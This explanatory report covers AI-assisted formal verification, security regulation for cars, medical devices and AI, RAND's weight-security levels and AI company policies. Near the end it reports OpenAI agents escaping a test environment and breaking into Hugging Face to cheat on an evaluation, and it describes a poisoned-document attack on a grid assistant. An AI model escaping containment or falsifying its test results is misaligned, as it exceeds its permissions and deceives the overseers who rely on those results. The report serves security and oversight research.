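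That same month, de Moura, who created Lean, described a more promising result in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026). Ten agents had built a small programming language in a weekend and proved 52 theorems about it, in about 7,400 lines, while de Moura wrote none of the code. By July, agents had also written and verified security software that included encryption and a chat client, according to *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026). The proof tool established 49,280 statements about the code, and human supervision cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than it does for comparable verification by hand. For most of the software, though, the proofs showed only that it would not fail with errors such as reading outside a list. The agents proved full correctness for selected cryptographic routines.

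On 10 November, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that had verified core parts of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp (Tom's Hardware, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*). People and agents wrote specifications of the protocol's security and of how the processor behaves. The agents then produced about 1.2 million lines on the cryptographic reasoning and 5.3 million lines showing, instruction by instruction, that the compiled code implements the protocol. They marked 1% of the material for people to review. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the agents proved, among other properties, that messages from before and after a temporary compromise of a device stay secret.

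The work took four weeks, when it would normally take experts years. But according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, the team could build on earlier verification of parts of Signal, and DeepMind has not said what the computing cost. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a hospital could afford to have its drug pumps verified the same way. AI-assisted verification is also starting to be used on ordinary production software. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes using agents to help verify new code for the company's encryption library.

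Software proofs are approaching the size of the largest proofs in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, at roughly 17 million lines. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* gives about 16 million lines for a 7,654-page reference work, and *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) reports 6.94 million for a collection of results in algebra.

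| Subject of the proof | Who wrote the proof | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert compiler | People | 42,000, including the compiler |
| seL4 kernel | People | 480,000 |
| Signal's core code | AI agents, with specifications reviewed by experts | About 6.5 million |
| Universal algebra | AI agents | 6.94 million |
| Stacks Project | AI agents | About 16 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician and an AI | About 17 million |

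Line counts are a crude measure, because some authors and languages need more lines for the same argument. The more important difference is how much people have to read to know what the computer has checked. In the algebra project, a single file of 91 lines defines the central notions. The Signal proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. Nobody has proved those lines correct, so people have to check them.

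### Specifications that miss the danger

Reviewing 26,000 lines is still much better than reviewing 6.5 million, for the same reason that a small trusted computing base is better than a large one. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. They also did not want AI to both set the goals and write the proofs. One of them, Swarat Chaudhuri, compared this to AI taking exams it had written itself.

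A program can meet a precise security specification and still let intruders in. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But in 2017, the username "admin" and the password "admin" were valid credentials at Equifax. Its login program could have met that specification while letting in anyone who guessed them or who had stolen another user's password.

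DeepMind tested its specifications by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. In both cases the agents proved that the altered code was insecure. The test is useful because a specification that was too weak would have let the bugs through, but it covers only two known mistakes. Philipp's agents produced some defects that the proof tool could not detect. People found these by comparing the software's output with known correct answers, connecting the software to other programs and reviewing it.

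A proof does not cover anything outside its specification. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* notes that the Signal work does not cover group chats. Tom's Hardware adds that the work probably would not catch an app altered to copy messages before encrypting them. The quadcopter's proofs guaranteed that it would act on every valid message that reached it, but a jammer could block the messages.

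### Hardware, side channels and proof checkers

A program with a perfect proof can still fail on a faulty chip. Engineers can prove properties of a chip's design, but not that a particular chip has no defect. The proof's assumptions about the hardware can also be wrong. When researchers tested C compilers on randomly generated programs, they found 325 bugs, including a few in CompCert, a partly verified compiler. According to Fisher and colleagues, the CompCert bugs were in an unverified part and in the compiler's description of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the researchers found no wrong translations by the verified part.

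A side channel leaks information through something other than a program's intended output, such as the time it takes or the power it uses. Suppose a program checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first wrong letter. It can be proved to accept only the right password. But a guess with the correct first letter takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker who can measure the time can find the letters one by one. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 208 guesses (8 × 26) instead of up to about 209 billion (26⁸). Engineers can prevent the leak by making every comparison take the same time, but a proof covers this only if the specification includes time.

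The program that checks the proofs may have bugs, as Lean has had. Lean's users therefore run several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Wheeler's defence against Thompson's compiler uses the same idea.

People can also weaken proof checking to save time. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a proof that needed about 478,000 hours of processor time and used an option that lets Lean accept the result of a compiled program without checking each step. The researchers got Lean to accept a proof of a false statement by using a small test program compiled from an outdated definition. In standard logic, anything follows from a falsehood, so someone who can prove a false statement can also "prove" that any program is secure. To guard against this, the researchers rechecked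 a sample of the real proof by a slower method. Lean's main mathematical library does not accept proofs that use the option.

Even a sound proof about a program doesn't cover the software that runs it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an automated search for crashes in a verified file-compression program. The search found a memory error in the Lean software that runs the program.

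### Cryptographic assumptions

Proofs about secure communication usually assume that attackers cannot break the underlying cryptography. Clubic reports that the Signal proof assumes some basic cryptographic functions are secure. The quadcopter's guarantee also depends on attackers not being able to forge credentials. If they could, the quadcopter would still drop every message whose credentials failed its check, but forged credentials would pass.

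Nobody has proved that the standard methods of encryption are unbreakable. People rely on them because experts have tried for decades to break them and failed. A security proof that assumes they are unbreakable therefore depends partly on the same kind of evidence as a test by hired hackers, and a more capable attacker can show that the assumption is false.

The two companies' unreleased models turned out to be such attackers when they found the weaknesses in some of today's cryptography. The companies withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which the US standards institute NIST approved to withstand future quantum computers. Those standards use different mathematics. The weaknesses are also unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, a family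 of methods that includes some post-quantum ones.

Both companies have brought forward their own move to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secrets, sounded more alarmed and warned of a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. The two assessments are compatible, because a weakness that nobody can exploit today may still endanger information that has to stay secret for 20 years. A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA also asked the companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The joint statement argues that stopping would not keep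 adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The new standards rest on unproved assumptions too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. No production system was using HAWK. Signal already has post-quantum protection for message secrecy, but Libnanews notes that it still relies on older assumptions to confirm two people's identities when they connect. Because the companies haven't named the algorithms, outsiders cannot tell whether the new findings affect this step.

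Part of a proof can still be useful after one of its assumptions fails. The Signal proof describes each basic function by a contract stating what it must guarantee. If engineers replace a weak function with one that meets the same contract, much of the proof should carry over.

### The dispute over provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof from kernels to the whole technological world. They argue that alignment training is too weak against attackers, and that proof is humanity's strongest means of controlling AI because no intelligence can do what is provably impossible. In their plan, people decide on the specifications with help from AI. AI writes programs and proofs that the programs meet those specifications, and humans keep control of the proof checker. Secure hardware refuses to run any program without a valid proof.

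In one proposed scenario, terrorists try to use AI to make a deadly virus. The AI would not produce a design unless it could prove the design harmless. If it produced a harmful design anyway, the DNA synthesis machine would require its own proof of safety, and so would the drones meant to spread the virus. An attacker would have to defeat several checks in a row.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues for mathematical proof of safety partly on logical grounds. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of its safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. The first step is right in principle, but the way in might be to guess a 128-bit secret key, and trying every possible key at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10 billion billion years. Failing to find a proof also doesn't show that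 none exists. The argument gives a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that every system without one is unsafe in practice.

Andrew Dickson's reply, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), starts from the fact that a proof is about symbols, not physical effects such as what a virus does to the body. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

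A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need a model of what it does to people. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells that are more complicated. The model would also need data about the body. Mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1,400 terabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at that rate would produce 1.4 billion terabytes. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to overcome these difficulties until it was far beyond human ability, and by then it would be too late.

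Dickson's last objection resembles a problem with the infusion pump's safety case. Even if a proof about a DNA machine is valid, a buyer has to know that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet is in a worse position, because they can't inspect the machine at all.

A reader's comment on Dickson's essay objects that it attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one made by the people it criticizes. They also suggest narrower guarantees, such as a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This requires only a reliable comparison with the list, not a simulation of a human body. It is a much more realistic goal, but it offers no protection against new pathogens that aren't on the list.

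The Signal work strengthens Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 prediction that AI would soon be able to verify programs on a large scale, because AI has now done so for one important library. AI also helped write the specifications, which is more than Dickson's essay would lead a reader to expect. But those specifications concern software and cryptography, where people can define exactly what they want. No comparable advance has produced a definition of a harmless DNA sequence, so Dickson's main objection stands.

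### Proving the software around a model

A security proof can hold even if nobody understands the AI model. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a system that protects an agent's stored memory, with proofs of its security in Lean. The theorems cover "arbitrary agent strategies", so they hold whatever the model does. One theorem is about two runs that start with the same approved memories but face different attacks. Under its stated conditions, both runs end with the same actions, replies and protected information. The proofs cover a single-user version of the system, and an attack can still change the text that someone pastes in.

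HACMS used the same principle for its geofence, a verified monitor that keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area. The monitor overrides the other software whenever that software would take the aircraft out of the area, so the guarantee holds even if the other software is faulty or malicious. In the final tests, malicious software could not get the helicopter out of its zone, whether a disloyal maintenance worker installed it or it came preinstalled on a camera. The helicopter could still do damage inside the zone, because the monitor restricted only where it flew.

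Proving how the model itself will behave is much harder. The proof about adding up a list covers infinitely many lists because the function repeats one simple step. A language model has billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows of a similarly simple property that would guarantee it never gives harmful advice. Nobody can define harmful advice exactly, either. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the inner workings of these models are probably too messy to verify. They expect the powerful programs in their plan to be mostly ordinary code, which AI would extract from what neural networks have learned.

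A talk titled *Provably Safe AI* describes a small success with this approach. An automated method analyzed a neural network that had learned to add, wrote a Python program that did the same, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training set. Such a proof requires an exact definition of the task, which addition has. Another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to build verified software but argues that this cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself, and that verified tools alone could not compete with generally capable AI.

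For the owner of an AI agent, proofs about the surrounding software mainly lower c, the chance of a takeover, and h, the chance that a takeover causes serious harm. A verified monitor can guarantee that the agent never pays out more than $100 a day, even if an attacker controls every word the model produces. But it can't detect a $90 payment to a permitted plumber for work the plumber never did.

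## Security as a condition of deployment

Nobody can prove that the software in a car or medical device has no vulnerabilities, so regulators of these products have had to accept less than proof. They can require evidence of good process, such as a written risk assessment and a plan for updates. They can also require evidence of resistance, meaning that skilled people tried to break in and failed. The choice matters because a company with thorough paperwork may still sell a product that any competent attacker could break into.

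### Cars after the Jeep hack

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could remotely hijack a 2014 Jeep Cherokee through a flaw in Uconnect, its internet-connected entertainment system. According to SecurityWeek, they could shut off the engine and disable the brakes. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, had released a software fix a few days before they published, but it then also recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) cites a newspaper report that the company issued the recall under government pressure.

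FCA US treated the vulnerability as a safety defect. In its letter to some owners, *Important Safety Recall*, the company explained that unauthorised access could have made the car behave in ways that distracted the driver and caused a crash. The letter does not mention any actual crash.

UN Regulation 155 requires security checks before vehicles are sold, whereas a recall comes afterwards. The EU began applying it to all new cars in July 2024. The text in force, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), covers motorcycles, cars, lorries and trailers with at least one electronic control unit. A manufacturer first needs a certificate from a national approval authority, valid for up to three years, showing that it has sound processes for finding risks, testing vehicles, and detecting and responding to attacks. These processes have to continue until the last vehicle of a type is off the road.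 The manufacturer then needs a separate approval from the same authority for each type of vehicle.

The authority has to refuse approval if the manufacturer did not assess the risks exhaustively, left a known risk without proportionate protection, tested too little, or did not supply enough information to judge the vehicle's security. The risk assessment has to consider a long list of threats, from disloyal staff with access to the manufacturer's servers to infected USB sticks. The list also includes unnecessarily open network ports, like the one Miller and Valasek used to reach the Jeep.

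This is partly evidence that the car can resist attack. The manufacturer has to test its protections before approval, and the authority also has to test a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, focusing on the highest risks. But the authority's test checks that the manufacturer installed the protections it described, which is easier to pass than a determined attack. The regulation also doesn't specify how capable an attacker the car should withstand. Two authorities could therefore apply quite different standards in good faith, which the regulation tries to limit by making them share their methods and comment on each other's.

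A manufacturer can currently get its certificate from one country and its vehicle approval from another. Britain wants a single authority to issue both, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) describes its May proposal to make split approvals a ground for refusal. Industry groups said this would be impractical. They suggested instead that manufacturers give the second authority more information, and that the authority could refuse approval if the information was insufficient. In September a UN working party adopted an amended version of the British proposal, which goes to a vote in March 2027, according to the record attached to OICA and CLEPA's *UN R155* (2026).

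An authority that refuses approval must notify other authorities, but the regulation does not require it to tell the public, so outsiders cannot easily count refusals. They can, however, see which models carmakers stopped selling. *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models* (Kaufmann, 2024) lists Volkswagen's Up and T6.1 van, three Porsche models, and older cars from Audi, Renault and Smart. Volkswagen's brand chief said that compliance would have required a completely new electronic architecture, which was too expensive. Mercedes-Benz said the rules did not affect its range. Companies rarely give up sales over a formality, so the rule evidently has some effect.

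After approval, the manufacturer must report new attacks at least once a year and confirm that its protections still work. The authority can withdraw the certificate if the report is inadequate. Security claims need this kind of regular review, although a year is a long time when attackers can exploit a new vulnerability within days.

### Medical devices

In the United States, section 524B of the food and drug law has applied since March 2023 to new medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, as the section is titled in the U.S. Code, requires the manufacturer to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after the device goes on sale. The manufacturer must also have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure, provide patches,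 as soon as possible for critical flaws, and supply a list of the device's software components. Such a list would have helped website owners who did not know they were running React.

The statute therefore mostly requires good process, but the FDA asks for more. Its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), treats security as part of a device's safety. Without adequate security controls across the system, the FDA writes, "there is no reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". This is very close to the argument that a hackable system cannot support a safety claim. Under the guidance, manufacturers should show that they have put the controls in place and tested them. The guidance is not binding, but breaking the statute's rules on secure processes and patches is a prohibited act.

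The agency expects more evidence for riskier devices. A simple, unconnected thermometer needs little, but one that helps control a patient's treatment needs much more. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also explain how a device would resist an attack that harms many patients at once. The example given is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart together and there are too few staff to watch every patient. Manufacturers should also report how long it takes to patch a vulnerability and, as far as they know, how long the patch then takes to reach all the devices in use. The delay in getting the patch to everyone was the larger problem with React2Shell.

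FDA (2023) gave manufacturers a grace period until October of that year, after which it would expect applications to contain the required information. It does not seem to publish how many applications it has turned away for poor security. Blue Goat Cyber's *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (2026) reviews more than 30 letters in which the agency asked applicants for more information. About 90% of the letters found gaps in the list of components, often because the manufacturer had not said how long each component would receive support. Reviewers also rejected vulnerability scans offered in place of penetration tests. A scan only looks for known flaws, and the reviewers insisted on evidence that the product could resist someone trying to break in. The letters are a small sample from a firm that sells security services to manufacturers, and a request for more information delays an approval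 without refusing it.

### European rules for AI

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in machinery, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists attacks specific to AI, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes.

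Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks, but for most high-risk uses the provider checks its own compliance, and no outsider has to try attacking the system before deployment. The requirement for an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity also means little without technical standards, which European standards bodies have been slow to finish. Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

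Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models with simulated attacks and adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on sale. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Unlike a car maker, however, a developer doesn't need permission before release. A voluntary code of practice goes further than the law by asking developers to state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing.

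The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, though not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. React would have met the requirement on known vulnerabilities until the day Davidson reported its flaw, because nobody responsible for React knew about the flaw before then.

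Most manufacturers will assess their own products under this law, but firewalls and some other sensitive products need an outside assessment. A high-risk AI system that meets the law's security requirements generally also counts as meeting the security part of Article 15. A chatbot that people use only through a website mostly falls outside the law because it is a service, not a product.

### RAND's five security levels

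None of these laws specifies how strong an attacker an AI developer must withstand. The research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five levels of protection for model weights and defined each by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, limits on who can reach sensitive files |
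| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Attacks by an elite outside team, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on an isolated network, eight independent layers |

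RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and raiding the building. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND generally assigned each protection to the level meant for the least capable attackers who could use the method it blocks. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company that thinks mainly about criminals may have overlooked them.

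The layers matter because their effects can multiply. If each layer lets through one attack in ten and the layers are independent, one attack in 100 gets past two layers and one in 100 million gets past eight. If one administrator's password opens all eight, they protect little better than one. A second, poorly protected copy of the weights also defeats the layers, since a thief can steal that copy instead.

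Each level is defined by resistance to attack, but the protections listed for it are only estimates of what that resistance requires. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about what would stop the most capable attackers. Some thought the level 3 protections would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A company that has installed every protection on the level 4 list therefore has good evidence that it followed the list, but experts dispute how much resistance those protections provide.

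RAND did not intend the list as a standard or a set of compliance rules, and the list doesn't specify which level a given model needs. It also covers only theft. Even if an email assistant's weights can't be stolen, the assistant may still follow an instruction hidden in an email.

Outsiders have no agreed way to check what security level a company has reached. *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on the views of more than 20 experts, ranks methods for auditing AI companies seventh among the field's most important tasks. It ranks specifications for top-tier attack testing second for cost-effectiveness. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells both auditing and attack testing, and they disclose that their advice could bring the company business. They are probably still right that such methods are missing, since RAND's experts could not agree on what the higher levels require.

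### What the AI companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that ties protection to what a model can do. The table compares the main features of Anthropic's version of February 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| Company | Ability that triggers protection | Security it calls for | Who decides | If protection lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
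| Anthropic | Serious help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | Enough to stop most criminals and ordinary insiders, but not a state that targets the company | Its leadership, with outside review of some risk reports | No firm promise to stop alone |
| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI | Safeguards against misuse and theft before release | Its leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Release waits, and at the "critical" level development has to stop too |
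| Google DeepMind | Serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, or a large speed-up of AI research | About RAND's level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks, and levels 3 to 4 for AI research | Internal governance bodies | General release waits for an approved safety case |

Only Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends them for the whole industry, because a thief who cannot steal one company's model can steal a similar one elsewhere. This is a reasonable point about theft, though it also gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

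Anthropic's policy has changed most. In May 2025, the company first applied its third level of protection to a model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had the relevant abilities. Shortly before, it had reduced the types of insiders this level had to stop. The policy's February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also drops an earlier promise to hold back models whose protections were not ready. One reason the company cited was RAND's conclusion that level 5 was not yet possible.

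An AI company that can't meet its own rule can rewrite it, whereas a car maker that can't meet Regulation 155 has to stop selling the car. Rewriting the rule is at least more honest than keeping a promise that nobody can fulfil. OpenAI's policy also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk will not rise much. OpenAI added controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but like the Jeep recall, they came after the harm.

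These policies are no longer purely voluntary, because since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks that include how they protect unreleased weights. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but each company still writes its own framework. All three policies give outsiders evidence mainly of the companies' procedures. The companies hire people to attack their systems, but the public usually sees only a summary and seldom learns how far the attackers got.

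Companies have still held models back. In 2026, Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview because it worried about what customers might do with the model's hacking ability, and OpenAI did so with Astra 6.1 because it worried about what the model might do by itself. Neither decision depended on whether somebody could steal the weights.

### The case for barring insecure systems

Fiat Chrysler could repair the Jeeps because it knew which cars it had sold. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, so security checks only help if they happen before the theft. Developers also have to check an AI system before deploying it if nobody can undo its mistakes, as with one that controls an infusion pump.

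A developer also has too little reason to pay for security when other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose better protection would cost a developer $20 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm, of which $10 million would fall on the developer. The developer would lose $10 million by buying the protection, although society would gain $80 million. Customers cannot easily correct this by choosing a more secure product, because they can't tell which products are more secure. A rule that bars insecure products makes every seller pay for the protection.

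Security is also easier to include when designers know the rule in advance. Volkswagen found it too expensive to rebuild the electronics of an old van, but the designer of a new one can include the protection from the start. The FDA likewise asks engineers to build security into a device rather than add it afterwards. A daily limit on an AI agent's payment tool is easier to introduce before customers depend on unlimited payments.

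### Costs, paperwork and rivals

Barring a product from sale does not always remove the danger. The old Volkswagens stayed on the road, and their owners may keep them longer if new cars cost more. Motor1's *Cybersecurity Law Forces Porsche To Kill Gas-Powered Macan In Europe* reports that the petrol Macan would remain on sale in the United States. American buyers could still get a car whose electronics Porsche considered too expensive to bring up to the European standard.

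Reviewers can also miss serious faults in the products they approve. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research showing that, of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved during one decade, more than a third later had serious recalls. The study was not about cybersecurity, and some of those devices would probably have done more harm without the review. Still, the recalled devices had no consistent features for reviewers to look for, which suggests that officials need to keep monitoring products after approval.

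Approval requirements can also delay security fixes. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer has to notify the authority of any change that affects a vehicle's technical performance on cybersecurity. The authority can accept the change at once or ask for more tests, so it faces the same choice as the owner of an infusion pump, between patching quickly and keeping the version that was tested. An AI developer that changes its model every few weeks would make the authority face this choice far more often.

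Critics also worry that strict rules help rivals. Hogg (2024) suggested that Regulation 155 might benefit Chinese car makers entering Europe. But those companies must obey the same regulation there, so any advantage presumably comes from having newer designs, which is more or less what the rule should encourage. The objection is stronger for AI, where much of the restraint is voluntary or applies only in some countries. A careful developer that delays a model by six months may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the public then gets the less secure model anyway. This is a good argument for applying the same rule to every seller in a market, but a weaker one for having no rule, because thieves and hijackers can still do harm with the careless company's model.

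The hardest objection to answer is that security requirements would become box-ticking, because it is much easier to check that a developer followed a process than that its system can resist an attack. An official can confirm in an afternoon that a risk assessment exists, while a serious attempt to steal a model's weights may take an expert team months. Regulators could require outsiders to make such attempts and set a minimum budget for them, but they would first need the testing specifications that *AI Security Priorities* found missing.

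### Limited, reversible deployment

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes bounded deployment, a middle course between barring a system and releasing it without limits. The owner limits what the AI may do, what it can connect to and how far the consequences of a failure can spread. In practice, this means narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, a way to undo actions, and human approval for important steps.

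Bounded deployment mainly lowers h, the chance that a takeover leads to serious harm, so it helps even an owner who has no idea how likely a takeover is. It also limits the damage from shared flaws. If an organisation plans to run 1,000 identical agents but starts with 50, an attacker with one exploit can hijack at most 50. An approval authority could similarly let an AI system only recommend drug doses for a year before deciding whether it may set them.

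However, a trial period without incidents is limited evidence of security. If 50 agents run for a year without a serious accident, the rule of three puts the yearly accident rate below about 6% per agent, assuming that accidents are independent. This calculation doesn't limit the risk of attack, because a patient attacker may wait until the agents control something worth taking. The owner therefore needs to reassess security before each increase in an agent's permissions, and to have skilled people try to hijack the agent in a test that gives it the new permissions.

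Human approval is also weaker than it looks. Thapa and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that helps run an electricity grid. An attacker alters one of the documents the assistant uses, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The operator, who is tired, short of time and missing information, approves the action because it seems to follow procedure. A separate program that blocked any switching outside safe limits would be more reliable here, if engineers could specify those limits.

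Bounded deployment also does little to prevent theft of a model's weights. Restricting a model to 50 vetted customers doesn't change the weights a thief could steal. An owner can expand an agent's permissions gradually, but the weights need full protection as soon as they exist.

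## Does security work done now make later AI safer?

Security work done now could make later AI safer in four ways, even though most of the software protected by the patches and permission checks of 2026 will be gone by 2030. It could keep powerful models away from thieves, protect the tests and records that people use to judge a model, remove flaws that a hostile AI might exploit, and leave behind skilled people and good habits. The theft of a model can't be undone, and the models of 2030 will probably be far more attractive to thieves than today's.

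### The 2015 agenda on the long term

Russell and colleagues did not know whether long-term progress in AI would make security easier or harder. AI systems would become more complex, and AI-based attacks might be extremely effective. But defenders would have AI too, and with more reliable low-level software, hardened systems might become much less vulnerable than those of 2015. From a cryptographic perspective, the contest seemed to favour defenders, which Russell and colleagues considered a possible reason to pursue defensive research "wholeheartedly".

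They did not explain the remark about cryptography. The usual reasoning is that defenders can make a secret key much harder to guess with little extra computation, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key slows a modern cipher somewhat but multiplies the attacker's search by 2¹²⁸, about 3 × 10³⁸. Faster computers cannot make up that difference if the attacker can only guess the key.

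Russell and colleagues also considered attacks from inside, by the AI itself. If people cannot be sure how a very capable AI will behave, they might run it in a "container", an environment that limits what it can reach. Russell and colleagues thought that a container that could hold any possible AI might be too hard to build, and that engineers might do better to design an AI and its container together. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment of this kind through flaws in its package server. Russell and colleagues had also recommended automated searches for exploitable flaws, and such a search of the server might have found these flaws first.

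### Keeping powerful models from thieves

Ladish, who then worked on security at Anthropic, and Heim, who worked on AI governance, argued for this work in 2022 in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. They expected states to see very advanced AI as strategically valuable, as states once saw nuclear weapons, and to try to steal it. A careful developer could then lose its model to someone who would run it carelessly. The threat of theft also adds to competitive pressure, since a developer has less reason to slow down for testing if a rival could catch up by stealing its model.

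Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, added that thieves differ from typical AI developers. Most plans for handling an AI with uncertain aims require the people in charge to be patient and restrained. Someone who steals a model because they feel they are losing a race is probably less patient and restrained.

Past thefts give good reason to expect serious attempts to steal AI model weights. Ladish and Heim cite Chinese hackers who targeted more than 100 US drone companies between 2011 and 2013. Ladish also describes the theft of plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost over $50 billion. The thieves started with suppliers that had weaker security and worked inwards. Less expert attackers also succeed. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group that may have consisted largely of teenagers, got into the chipmaker Nvidia by tricking people,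 and took source code and 71,000 employees' login details. A thief with enough chips could use stolen weights immediately, without the manufacturing that a stolen aircraft design requires.

A reader of Ladish and Heim objected that little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. That is probably true of ideas, which researchers publish or take with them to new jobs, but less true of weights that a company keeps secret. Open models are a bigger problem for the argument. AI experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 estimated that models with public weights trail the best closed ones by about 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. If that gap persists, a developer who stops every thief delays the spread of a dangerous ability by about a year at most. The delay is much more valuable if the developer uses it to discover the danger and warn people.

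Protecting AI models from theft already keeps those with strong hacking skills away from criminals. Isolated networks, vetted staff and special hardware could also protect later models, but they take a long time to put in place. According to Ladish, RAND suggested that the research needed for its highest level of protection might take as long as five years, so a developer that waits until it has a model worth that protection will start too late.

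### Protecting tests, records and oversight

Deployment decisions rest on test results, which a rival, an employee or the model itself could falsify. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. If they had succeeded unnoticed, OpenAI would have recorded a high score for solving problems when the agents had stolen the answers.

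The Singapore group wants better infrastructure for outside testers. Ideally, testers could examine a model thoroughly without being able to copy its weights, so the developer would keep its secrets. The developer would also be unable to see exactly which tests they ran, so it could not train the model to pass them. *AI Security Priorities* recommends studying how an AI might attack the machines it runs on, and ranks this fifth for cost-effectiveness.

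Secure records already help investigators reconstruct break-ins. They should become more useful as models improve, because people will be less able to judge an AI's work by looking at it. The July break-in is only one case, but it is direct evidence that a model may interfere with its own test.

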